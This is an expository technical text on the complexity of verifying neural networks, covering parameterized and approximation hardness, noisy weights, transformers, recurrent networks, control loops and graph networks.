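The proof that reachability is NP-hard concerns exact answers and uses networks with one input per logical variable and weights that fit together exactly. Hardness proofs now also exist for three seemingly easier settings: few inputs, random noise in the weights, and approximate answers. In practice, the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, training leaves some randomness in every weight, and an estimate of the largest possible output may be enough.

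### Could a small number of inputs help?

Listing all the linear regions of a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of up to n neurons takes up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, a bound that grows exponentially with d. With ten inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the bound is 10^30 steps. An algorithm that needed 2^d · n² steps would take about a billion for the same network.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if some algorithm solves it in at most f(d)·N^c steps, where N is the length of the written problem and c is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of N cannot depend on d.

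Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. Vertex Cover asks for k vertices that touch every edge. If an edge is still untouched, one of its two ends must be in the set, so an algorithm can try both. After k choices there are at most 2^k cases, so the problem is FPT in k. Clique asks for k vertices all joined to each other, like the 300 mutual friends on Facebook. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that removes k from the exponent of n.

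The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique with a new k that depends only on the old parameter. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique in this sense, so it isn't FPT unless FPT = W[1]. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but as with P and NP, nobody has proved it.

The classes W[2], W[3] and so on lie above W[1]. The standard problem for each is to decide whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. The number in brackets, called the level, is the largest number of gates with more than two inputs allowed on any path through the circuit. Theorists expect each level to be harder than the one below.

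Some questions about networks are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of inputs, d. For example, Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm that decides whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different input vectors the same output, in (d+1)^d steps times a polynomial factor. But they show that reachability is probably not FPT, even with one hidden layer.

### Finding a clique with one input per colour

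The reduction from 3-SAT needs an input for every variable, so Froese and colleagues start instead from a version of Clique in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. This version is also W[1]-hard. Each of their network's k inputs corresponds to one colour, and its value encodes the chosen vertex of that colour.

Take a graph with two red vertices, numbered 1 and 2, two green ones, numbered 4 and 8, and two blue ones, numbered 13 and 21. Its edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 2–21. For each vertex with number w, the network adds a spike

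8·ReLU(x − w + 1/8) − 16·ReLU(x − w) + 8·ReLU(x − w − 1/8),

where x is the input for that vertex's colour. The spike is 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For each edge, the network adds a similar spike, twice as wide, that depends on the sum of two inputs and peaks at the sum of the two vertex numbers. The output y is the total of all the spikes.

The input (1, 8, 13) hits three vertex spikes. Its pairwise sums, 9, 14 and 21, all belong to edges, so y = 3 + 3 = 6. The input (2, 4, 21) also hits three vertex spikes, and its pairwise sums are 6, 23 and 25. There is no edge 4–21, so only the first two sums belong to edges and y = 3 + 2 = 5.

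The vertices must be numbered so that all pairwise sums differ. If the red vertices were 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3, so the network could not distinguish an edge from a missing edge.

Without a three-coloured clique, y is at most 5 for all real inputs, including those between vertex numbers. At most one spike per colour and one per pair of colours can be positive, so y > 5 requires six positive spikes. Each input is then within 1/8 of a vertex number, and the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their vertex numbers. An edge spike is positive there only if an edge joins those two vertices, so the three vertices form a clique.

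Subtracting 5 at the output gives a network that can produce a positive output exactly when the graph has the clique. The network has one hidden layer, with three neurons for each vertex and each edge, or 33 in this example. Deciding whether such a network can produce a positive output is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

### More layers, and a single input

Deeper networks allow reductions from harder problems. An example of the hitting set problem is to find three people out of 1,000 such that every committee on a long list includes at least one of them. Hitting set is W[2]-hard in the number of people to pick.

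A network for this problem has three inputs, with values such as 17, 402 and 873. The first hidden layer uses spikes to detect which people the inputs correspond to. The second applies the clause gadget from the 3-SAT reduction to each committee. The output adds up the results and subtracts one less than the number of committees, so it can be positive only if every committee includes at least one of the three people.

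Each additional hidden layer can evaluate another level of ANDs or ORs. Froese and colleagues use this to prove that deciding whether a network's output can be positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs, where ℓ is the number of layers, including the output layer.

If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with one input. The three numbers above fit into the single number 17,402,873. To recover the 17, a hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 1,000,000, 2,000,000, …, 999,000,000 the input has reached. For each threshold t it uses

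2·ReLU(x − t + 1/2) − 2·ReLU(x − t),

which rises from 0 to 1 just before t. The network then subtracts 17,000,000 and recovers the 402 in the next layer, and so on. The rest of the network works as before. An input that isn't a whole number may produce fractional values at this stage, but they can't create a false yes, because without a solution the rest of the network has no positive output for any real values.

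A network with a single input can have exponentially many linear regions, as in the sawtooth example, and the yes-or-no reachability question can also be hard for such networks. A small number of inputs guarantees a polynomial running time only if the number of layers is also fixed.

### Approximating the maximum

In the clique network with 5 subtracted, the largest output is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 otherwise. An estimate of this maximum within any multiplicative factor, even 1,000, would be positive only if the clique exists, so it would be enough to decide whether there is one. Froese and colleagues conclude that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor over a set given by linear inequalities is NP-hard. This approximation problem is also W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with ℓ layers.

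Allowing a fixed additive error instead doesn't make the problem easier, because one can multiply the output by 1,000. The maximum is then either 1,000 or at most 0, and an estimate within 400 of the true value is still enough to distinguish the two cases.

A program can still compute a sound upper bound quickly. Each of the six possible spikes is at most 1, so the output of the clique network is at most 6 − 5 = 1. This bound is correct for every graph with three colours, so it cannot be used to tell whether the clique exists. The hardness result limits the accuracy that a fast method can guarantee. Unless P = NP, any fast method for bounding the maximum is off by more than any given factor on some networks, though its bound may be tight on others.

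Another popular measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change with its input. A small value would prove robustness for every input at once. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and even approximating it within any factor is NP-hard with two. However, Froese and colleagues show that it can be computed in polynomial time if no weight after the first layer is negative and the size of an input change is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates.

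### Adding random noise to the weights

The hard networks so far depend on carefully matched weights, so they may be rare, and small random changes to the weights might remove the difficulty. Something similar happens with the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponentially long on some contrived problems. Spielman and Teng showed that after slight random changes to the numbers in any problem, the method's expected running time is polynomial. They called this approach smoothed analysis.

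*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies smoothed analysis to verification. An adversary picks a network, and then independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every weight and bias. The resulting values are clipped to between −2 and 2 and rounded to a fixed number of binary places. The verifier must answer correctly for the noisy network, and its running time is averaged over the noise.

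The proof again begins with a 3-SAT formula. Each clause gets four ReLU neurons. Write a, b and c for the values of its literals, so that each is some x or 1 − x. The clause contributes

(2/3)·[ReLU(a − 1/2) + ReLU(b − 1/2) + ReLU(c − 1/2)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3).

With one true literal this is 1/3 − 0, with two it is 2/3 − 1/3, and with three it is 1 − 2/3. The result is 1/3 in each case. With no true literal it is 0. The network's output g is the sum over all m clauses, and over inputs between 0 and 1 it satisfies

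max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

This formula holds because rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers g. Moving an input by δ away from 0 or 1 subtracts δ/3 from g for each occurrence of its variable in the clauses. A clause that is false after rounding can gain at most δ/3 for each of its literals, so the gains never exceed the losses. In the earlier example, (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3), g is 2/3 at the satisfying input (1, 0, 0) and −1/3 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

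Noise could spoil this construction for ordinary 3-SAT, because a single false clause lowers the maximum by only 1/3, while the noise affects about 14 parameters per clause and its total effect grows with m. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

With 600 clauses, the maximum is then either 200 or at most 180, and the safety property is that the output never exceeds 190. Soltanalian chooses σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. By his bounds, noise of this size moves the output by at most about 5.4 on average for any input, so it rarely moves the output by more than the margin of 10. The margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which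 is less than 10^(−32) for 600 clauses.

Suppose that some sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. One could then solve an NP-hard problem by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier, stopping it if it takes more than 100 times its expected running time. This would be a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that errs with probability below 1/3. BPP is the class of problems that have such algorithms, so every problem in NP would be in BPP, which most theorists consider very unlikely. The conclusion holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

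The argument depends on an adversary, who builds the network from a hard formula before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard, or that noise never helps a particular verifier. The noise is also small. If weights between −1 and 1 were stored in 8 bits, the gap between neighbouring values would be about 16σ. If the noise were doubled, Soltanalian's bound on its average effect would exceed the margin, so the proof does not cover noise of that size or larger.

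Verification gets harder still if an adversary controls the disturbance. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, asks whether some small change to the weights, such as one caused by a memory fault, can make a network unsafe. Both the weights and the inputs are then unknowns, and each neuron multiplies unknowns together. The question is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, even for networks without ReLU neurons, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time.

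### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 3 September 2026, Froese and colleagues still described listing all the linear regions as essentially the best possible method. They had proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide in ρ(d)·N^o(d) steps, for any function ρ, whether the output can be positive. Here o(d) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than d, such as √d. For a fixed number of inputs, they had a similar bound with the number of layers in the exponent.

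In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The improvement sets in extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and without the constant hidden in the O, the factor after n is 1 for 65,536 variables, and it falls to 1/2 only at 2^256 variables, or about 10^77. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that the algorithm will never beat CDCL, the search method behind practical SAT solvers.

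The bounds that Froese and colleagues derived from the hypothesis no longer have support. They could still be true, as Fortnow points out about such bounds in general, and nobody has found a verification algorithm that beats them. But we can no longer rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows like √d. The NP-hardness and W-hardness proofs still hold because they are reductions that don't use the hypothesis.

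W-hardness depends on the belief that FPT and W[1] differ, and the refutation removes one argument for that belief. If the two classes were equal, 3-SAT would have a subexponential algorithm, as *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains. This counted as evidence against equality until such an algorithm was found. But nobody knows how to argue in the other direction, from a fast 3-SAT algorithm to an FPT algorithm for Clique.

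The refutation implies that M[1], a class inside W[1], equals FPT. The two classes differ exactly if a certain version of the hypothesis is true, and the new algorithms refute that version too. W[1] may well be larger, and Molter still assumes FPT ≠ W[1].

### Rebuilding the lower bounds

Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. The network in the basic hardness proof grows only in proportion to the formula. If the hypothesis is true, their framework therefore implies that no exact verifier can handle every network with s ReLU neurons in 2^(s^0.99) steps, even allowing an extra polynomial factor. Trying all 2^s activation patterns is not much slower than that.

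Recovering the exponent d requires a different assumption. Molter describes a proposal by Szeider about finding a clique in a graph whose vertices form a k-by-k grid, where the clique must contain one vertex from each row. There are k^k, or 2^(k log k), ways to choose one vertex per row, and Szeider's hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^o(k log k) steps. This is the coloured clique problem again, with rows as colours, so it translates into a network with k inputs and polynomially many neurons. A verifier that took N^o(d) steps would refute the hypothesis. Szeider also shows that the hypothesis rules out solving Clique in general in F(k)·n^o(k) steps, which is the bound that Froese and colleagues need for their argument.

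Part of the old bound follows from FPT ≠ W[1] alone. Chen, Chor and colleagues prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for Certain Parameterized NP-Hard Problems* that unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm finds a hitting set of k elements among n in n^o(k) steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the whole problem. The network for this problem has 3kn neurons in its first hidden layer. So, under the same assumption, no verifier for networks with two hidden layers can run in w^o(d) steps times a polynomial in N, where w is the width of the first hidden layer. (Molter explains that arguments of this type require the saving in the exponent to be computable.) The full bound doesn't follow, because the second hidden layer has two neurons per committee and may be far wider than the first.

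### Why faster 3-SAT need not mean faster verification

To use a 3-SAT algorithm for verification, one has to translate a network into a formula, the reverse of what the hardness proofs do.

The standard method, which Brunner and colleagues describe, writes the computation as a circuit and introduces a new variable for the output of every gate. For a gate z = (x or y), it adds the clauses (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z), which force z to equal (x or y). The formula is a constant factor longer than the circuit, but it has about as many variables as the circuit has gates, and the running time of the new algorithms depends on the number of variables.

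The 6-bit network for handwritten digits from the last section has 784 inputs and 52,650 parameters. At ten gates per parameter, a low estimate for multiplying and adding 6-bit numbers, its formula has more than half a million variables. The bound for the new algorithms, again without the hidden constant, is then around 2^500,000. If each pixel can change by at most 1, there are at most 3^784 possible inputs, or about 2^1243. Trying them all would be far faster, but still infeasible.

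Leaving out the extra variables would make the clauses very long, and the new algorithms only work for clauses of a fixed length. Molter describes the same dilemma for cliques in a grid. Even a modest increase in the number of variables removes the advantage. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems that ask for a connected set of vertices in a graph. The natural formula for these problems has about n log n variables for n vertices, which makes the new bound worse than 2^n.

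With exact arithmetic, the only free choice is the s-bit activation pattern. But checking a pattern means solving a linear program, and a circuit for that has many more than s gates. According to Fortnow, a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new result falls far short of that.

The networks in the basic hardness proof are an exception, because anyone who recognises such a network can read the 3-SAT formula off its weights and run the new algorithm on the formula.

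## Transformers and other networks whose input has no fixed length

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs, such as 784 pixels or five measurements of two aircraft. A language model reads text of varying length, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Deciding whether some prompt within a given length limit makes the model produce a forbidden output is in NP under mild conditions. If the prompt can be any length, the problem can be EXPSPACE-complete or even undecidable, depending on the type of attention and the numerical precision.

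### How attention works

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and usually adds a positional code, which depends on the token's place in the text. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. An attention step mixes information from different positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately.

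For the attention step, three matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the layer does the following:

1. It computes a score for every position j, which is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each position's value by that position's weight and adds up the results.

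Real transformers use softmax in step 2, which makes each weight proportional to e^score. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which ignores every position whose score isn't the highest. Bollig uses the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7 to illustrate two kinds of hard attention:

| Weight function | Weights for the scores 3, 7, 4, 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484 |
| Average-hard attention | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
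| Unique-hard attention (leftmost) | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

Unique-hard attention picks a single position, so it needs a rule for ties, such as taking the leftmost or rightmost. Many transformers also have a mask, which stops each position from using later positions. Language models have a mask because they generate text from left to right.

Theoretical papers usually study transformers that accept or reject a text based on a number computed at the last position. Whether such a transformer accepts any text is a reachability problem, with acceptance as the forbidden output. For a language model, the forbidden output could be a particular next token. The model ranks that token first exactly when its final score is at least as high as every other token's, a condition that can be written as a list of linear inequalities.

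### Prompts within a fixed window

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. With a window of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5,000,000 prompts that fill the window. But each of them takes up only about two megabytes. If one triggers the forbidden output, it is a witness that anyone can check by running the model once. (If the forbidden output is a longer text, the check takes one run per token.)

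*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves bounds on the complexity of deciding whether a transformer accepts some text of at most n tokens. It assumes that the transformer's output can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the transformer and the length of the text. This is reasonable at finite precision, but softmax in exact arithmetic would bring back the difficulties with exponentials. Under this assumption, the problem is in NP if n is written in unary. If n is written in binary, an accepted text can be exponentially longer than the problem's description, and the upper bound rises to NEXPTIME. Both bounds are tight for a class of transformers with average-hard attention and detailed positional codes.

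The unary version is the natural one for large language models, because their billions of weights already make the written problem much longer than a window of a million tokens.

NP-hardness doesn't depend on hard attention, because the reduction from 3-SAT also works with softmax. For a formula with n variables, let the prompt consist of n tokens, each 0 or 1, and let the positional code give every position a coordinate of its own. A feed-forward step can store each token's truth value in that coordinate. If all scores are equal, softmax gives every position the weight 1/n, so attention collects all the truth values, divided by n, in the vector at the last position. The feed-forward network there multiplies them by n and evaluates the clauses as before. It needs no tests for 0 and 1, since no token stands for 1/2. (One more coordinate can show whether the prompt is too short.)

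With a fixed window and finite precision, exact reachability for transformers is in the same complexity class as it is for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

### Prompts of any length

Without a length limit, the answer depends on details that make no difference within a fixed window:

| Transformer | Deciding whether it accepts some text |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed bit-width, no mask, positional codes that repeat | In NEXPTIME |
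| Fixed bit-width, no mask, arbitrary positional codes | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard attention with masks | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Average-hard attention, precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Softmax with two layers, no mask, no positional codes, unlimited precision | Undecidable |

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove the results for fixed bit-widths and for average-hard attention. Their undecidability proof uses a tiling problem, which consists of a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may lie side by side or one above the other. A row of tiles can describe a computer's memory at one moment, and the vertical rules can force each row to follow from the one before. Deciding whether a valid tiling of any size exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

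In their version, the tiles form a triangle whose rows have one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. The input text lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer accepts it exactly when the tiling is valid. The positional code contains the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, which two layers use to compute each tile's row and column. Other attention heads then fetch the neighbouring tiles. For example, the fifth tile in the list is the second tile in the row of three, and its neighbour in the next row is at position 8. An attention head at position 5 fetches that neighbour, and a feed-forward network checks the pair against the tiling rules.

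This requires numbers large enough to hold a position. For a text of n tokens, about log n bits are enough, so the problem remains undecidable at that precision. With a fixed number of bits b, each coordinate has at most 2^b values, so the transformer can't represent every position in a long text differently. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if such a transformer has positional codes that repeat regularly and accepts any text at all, it accepts one of at most exponential length. Any longer text contains a stretch that one can cut out without changing the output. An accepted text of at most exponential length can therefore serve as proof of a yes answer, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

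### How a small transformer can force a very long text

Masking can make the shortest text that a fixed-precision transformer accepts far longer. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Their introductory example is a transformer that accepts only texts of the form

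0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b#…#1111b#

in which a four-bit counter runs from 0 to 15. A letter a, b or c follows each counter value, and only the pairs ab, ba, bc and cb may follow one another. Every accepted text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total.

To check the counter, the network has each # attend to the most recent # before it. The mask hides everything from the current position onwards, and the tie-breaking rule picks the rightmost of the remaining # signs. Earlier layers have copied the four bits in front of each # into its vector, so the network can compare the two counter values. The new value is one more than the old one if some bit changes from 0 to 1, all bits to its right change from 1 to 0, and all bits to its left stay the same. For example, 0111 becomes 1000. The network checks the pairs of letters similarly, by attending to the most recent letter.

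With N bits instead of four, the shortest accepted text has 2^N blocks, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with N.

To get from there to EXPSPACE, Bergsträßer and colleagues let the counter restart at 0 after it reaches its maximum. Each run of the counter becomes one row of a tiling that is 2^N tiles wide, with a tile in place of each letter. The horizontal rules apply to consecutive tiles, and the vertical rules apply to tiles with the same counter value in consecutive rows. Attention finds these vertical pairs by scoring how many bits of two counter values agree. For a tile with counter value 0110, an earlier tile with value 0100 scores 3 and one with value 0110 scores 4. Every earlier row contains a tile with the full score, and the tie-breaking rule picks the one in the row just before.

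Each row can now describe a memory of 2^N cells, and the tiling can have any number of rows. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is therefore EXPSPACE-complete.

The rows can contain a second counter. Bergsträßer and colleagues use tiles that simulate a machine with 2^n bits of memory. The machine counts from all zeros to all ones before it accepts, which takes at least 2^(2^n) steps, and each step needs a row. For n = 10, the shortest text that the transformer accepts has more than 10^308 symbols, although the transformer's size is polynomial in n.

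The upper bound comes from translating the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, which can express statements such as "there was a b at some earlier position". Unique-hard attention copies a single vector instead of averaging many, so the number of bits in each value depends on the transformer and not on the length of the text. The formula can therefore list all the vectors that might occur, and its length is at most exponential in the size of the transformer. Deciding whether some text satisfies a temporal formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, so exponential memory is enough to decide the same question for the transformer.

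This result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and picks the leftmost of those tied for the highest score, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Attention can then find the first matching position but not the most recent one, which the row-by-row comparison needs.

Deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. This question would arise when checking that compressing a model hasn't changed its behaviour.

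The NEXPTIME upper bound by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange doesn't contradict any of this, because their transformers have no mask. If an unmasked transformer's positional codes repeat every p places, swapping two tokens that are p places apart doesn't change the output, unless one of them is the last token or rounding depends on the order of a sum. Such a transformer can't find the most recent # in a long text.

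### Softmax and Hilbert's tenth problem

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no masks or positional codes. The result holds even though these transformers can't use the order of the tokens and can only count how often each token occurs.

Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, building on work by Robinson, Davis and Putnam, proved that no such algorithm exists. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues represent each unknown by a letter and its value by the number of times that letter occurs in a text. Their transformer accepts a text exactly when these counts solve the equation.

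The equation a·b = 6, for instance, has the solution a = 2 and b = 3, which the text aabbb represents. With an end marker added, the text has six positions. If all scores are equal, softmax gives each position the weight 1/6, and the transformer multiplies the counts as follows:

1. Attention averages a coordinate that is 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere. The result, 2/6, is then available at every position.
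2. A feed-forward step keeps this value at each b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. It computes ReLU(2/6 − (1 − u)), where u is 1 at each b and 0 at the other positions.
3. Attention averages again. Three positions hold 2/6 and three hold 0, so the average is 6/36, the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

The end marker occurs once, so the same steps give 1/36 for it. The equation holds exactly when 6/36 − 6·(1/36) = 0. Because the counts are whole numbers, the transformer can test this by checking that the difference is greater than −1/36 and less than 1/36.

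One layer is not enough for every polynomial equation, but two are, because any such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones. When the attention scores are equal, the weights are simple fractions, so the proof doesn't depend on the exponential function in softmax or on any idealisation of attention.

The theorem does depend on precision, because the transformer has to distinguish fractions that get smaller as the text gets longer. As with average-hard attention, a bit-width that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough, but no fixed bit-width is. In the bfloat16 format, for example, 1/1000 and 1/1001 are stored as the same number. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model that always runs in 16 bits.

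### How close these transformers are to trained ones

The EXPSPACE result holds at fixed precision, but it assumes hard attention. Softmax gives every position some weight, so it can only approximate hard attention, as *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) points out. If one position out of a million is to get 99% of the weight and the others have equal scores, its score must exceed theirs by about 18, and this margin has to grow with the length of the text. Softmax also splits weight equally between tied positions, so in the tiling construction it would average the cells from all earlier rows instead of picking the latest, unless positional codes favoured recent positions.

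Bergsträßer and colleagues note that unique-hard attention can recognise every set of texts that softmax can recognise at fixed precision. Limits on what hard-attention transformers can express therefore also apply to fixed-precision softmax transformers. Hardness results don't carry over in this way, because the hard-attention transformers that make the problem hard might have no softmax equivalent of similar size. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard for softmax at fixed precision.

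A second objection is that theorists build these transformers by hand, and training may never produce them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learn in practice, and none of the theories matched all the results. Theories based on hard attention often predict that transformers can't decide whether a text has more ones than zeros, but trained transformers can. Some other theories predict that deciding whether the number of ones is even should be easy, yet the transformers failed to fit even their training data. Predictions that a task is easy were less reliable than predictions that a task is hard, which Altabaa and colleagues explain by noting that predictions of ease usually come from handmade constructions that training need not find.

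Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The transformers were at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 letters, the length used in training, and at least 94% accurate on texts of up to 1,000. Training can thus produce some of the non-linear counting that their proof relies on. But testing a single inequality is much simpler than encoding an arbitrary polynomial system, and errors of a few per cent would ruin the encoding.

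Many constructions of powerful transformers assume that numerical precision increases with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made a negligible difference in its training experiments, although such theories suggest that extra precision should help.

Real windows are also finite. A window of a million tokens can hold the simple counter text with 15 bits (557,056 symbols) but not with 16 (1,179,648). The texts that make the problem EXPSPACE-hard don't fit into any window anyone could build. For a deployed model with a fixed window, the NP result is the relevant one.

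None of these theorems rules out incomplete verifiers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange report that every transformer verification method they found was incomplete. Such methods compute outer bounds on softmax, and *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) is a recent example.

### Recurrent networks and models that read their own output

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates a state of D numbers after each symbol. If each number has k bits, the network has at most 2^(kD) states and works like a finite automaton.

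If some text leads to a forbidden state, then so does a text with fewer than 2^(kD) symbols, because everything between two visits to the same state can be cut. An algorithm can search for such a path with the midpoint method used for quantised networks. This puts the problem in PSPACE if k is written in unary, even though the text can be any length. For 1,000 numbers of 8 bits, each state has 8,000 bits and the method stores about 8,000 states at once, which takes 8 megabytes. But there can be up to 2^8000 states, so the worst-case running time is impractical.

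The same bound on the number of states implies that a recurrent network needs a very large state to accept the same texts as the transformers constructed by Bergsträßer and colleagues. If the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, the recurrent network's state must have at least 2^n bits. For n = 40 that is 137 gigabytes, while the transformer's size stays polynomial in n.

With exact arithmetic, a recurrent network can store a whole text in one number. Suppose it reads a string of bits and replaces its stored number p with p/2 after a 0 and with p/2 + 1/2 after a 1. Starting from 0, the string 110 gives 1/2, then 3/4, then 3/8. In binary, 3/8 is 0.011, and the digits after the point are the string in reverse.

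Bollig uses this idea to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network with ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output accepts any text. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given two tables that each translate every letter into a string of bits, the problem is to decide whether some text has the same translation under both. For instance, if one table translates a as 1 and b as 11, and the other translates a as 11 and b as 1, then ab becomes 111 under both. No algorithm solves this problem for all pairs of tables. A recurrent network can compute the two translations as fractions while it reads the text, and it outputs exactly 1/2 if they are equal.

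A language model that reads its own output also runs in a loop. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) concludes that transformers that generate intermediate tokens can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. Whether such a model ever produces a forbidden output is then undecidable. However, the simulation needs unlimited room for the text. If the model has a fixed window and drops its oldest tokens as it generates new ones, the contents of the window are its entire state. A window of a million tokens takes about 17 million bits to store, so the model has finitely many states and the midpoint method applies. At finite precision, deciding whether any prompt leads to a forbidden output, however long the model runs, is therefore in PSPACE.

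### Control loops

A neural network that controls a machine also runs in a loop. In each round, it receives the machine's state and computes a command, and the machine then moves to a new state. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that whether such a system can ever enter a forbidden state is undecidable in exact arithmetic, even if the machine simply takes the network's output as its new state.

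Their proof simulates a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. Its program has numbered lines, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. Even so, no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops. The network has three inputs and three outputs, which hold the current line number and the two counters, and each round of the loop carries out one line of the program.

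To select the right line, the network uses one gadget per line. For line ℓ and current line number q, let t = q − ℓ. Then

ReLU(ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t))

is 1 if t = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. If line ℓ adds 1 to a counter, the network simply adds this value to the counter and to the line number. The other instructions take slightly larger gadgets. A network with six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough, and the system can start from a single known state, with everything set to 0.

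The counters must be able to grow without limit. If every number has a fixed number of bits, the loop has finitely many states, and the argument for recurrent networks applies. Limiting the number of rounds also makes the problem easier. If the machine computes a piecewise linear function, as a ReLU network does, one can chain T copies of the loop, one for each round, into a single network. Reachability within T rounds is then in NP if T is written in unary.

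Without such limits, Schilling and Zimmermann show that an algorithm can still find every violation for a fairly broad class of machines. This class includes machines that switch between several linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control. The algorithm checks one round, then two, then three, and so on until it finds a violation. If the system is safe, the algorithm runs forever.

### Graph networks

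Graph neural networks take as input a graph with any number of vertices, such as a molecule or a social network. Each vertex starts with a short list of numbers, and each layer updates the vertex's list using the sum of its neighbours' lists.

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, study properties such as "every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute gets a bot score of at least 0.6". Linear inequalities constrain the vertex's features and the network's output, and the property must hold whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Checking such a property is PSPACE-complete. The proof that polynomial memory is enough is simplest when each vertex can have only a few neighbours, as in chemistry, where a carbon atom has at most four.

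Verification here is PSPACE-hard with linear specifications and the bit-width written in unary, whereas PSPACE-hardness for ordinary quantised networks requires both a bit-vector specification and an exponential bit-width. The difference arises because a counterexample can be an exponentially large graph made of small numbers. After m layers, a vertex's output depends on all vertices up to m steps away. With four neighbours each and ten layers, the outermost level alone can have about a million vertices. An algorithm can explore this neighbourhood one branch at a time, reusing the memory for each.

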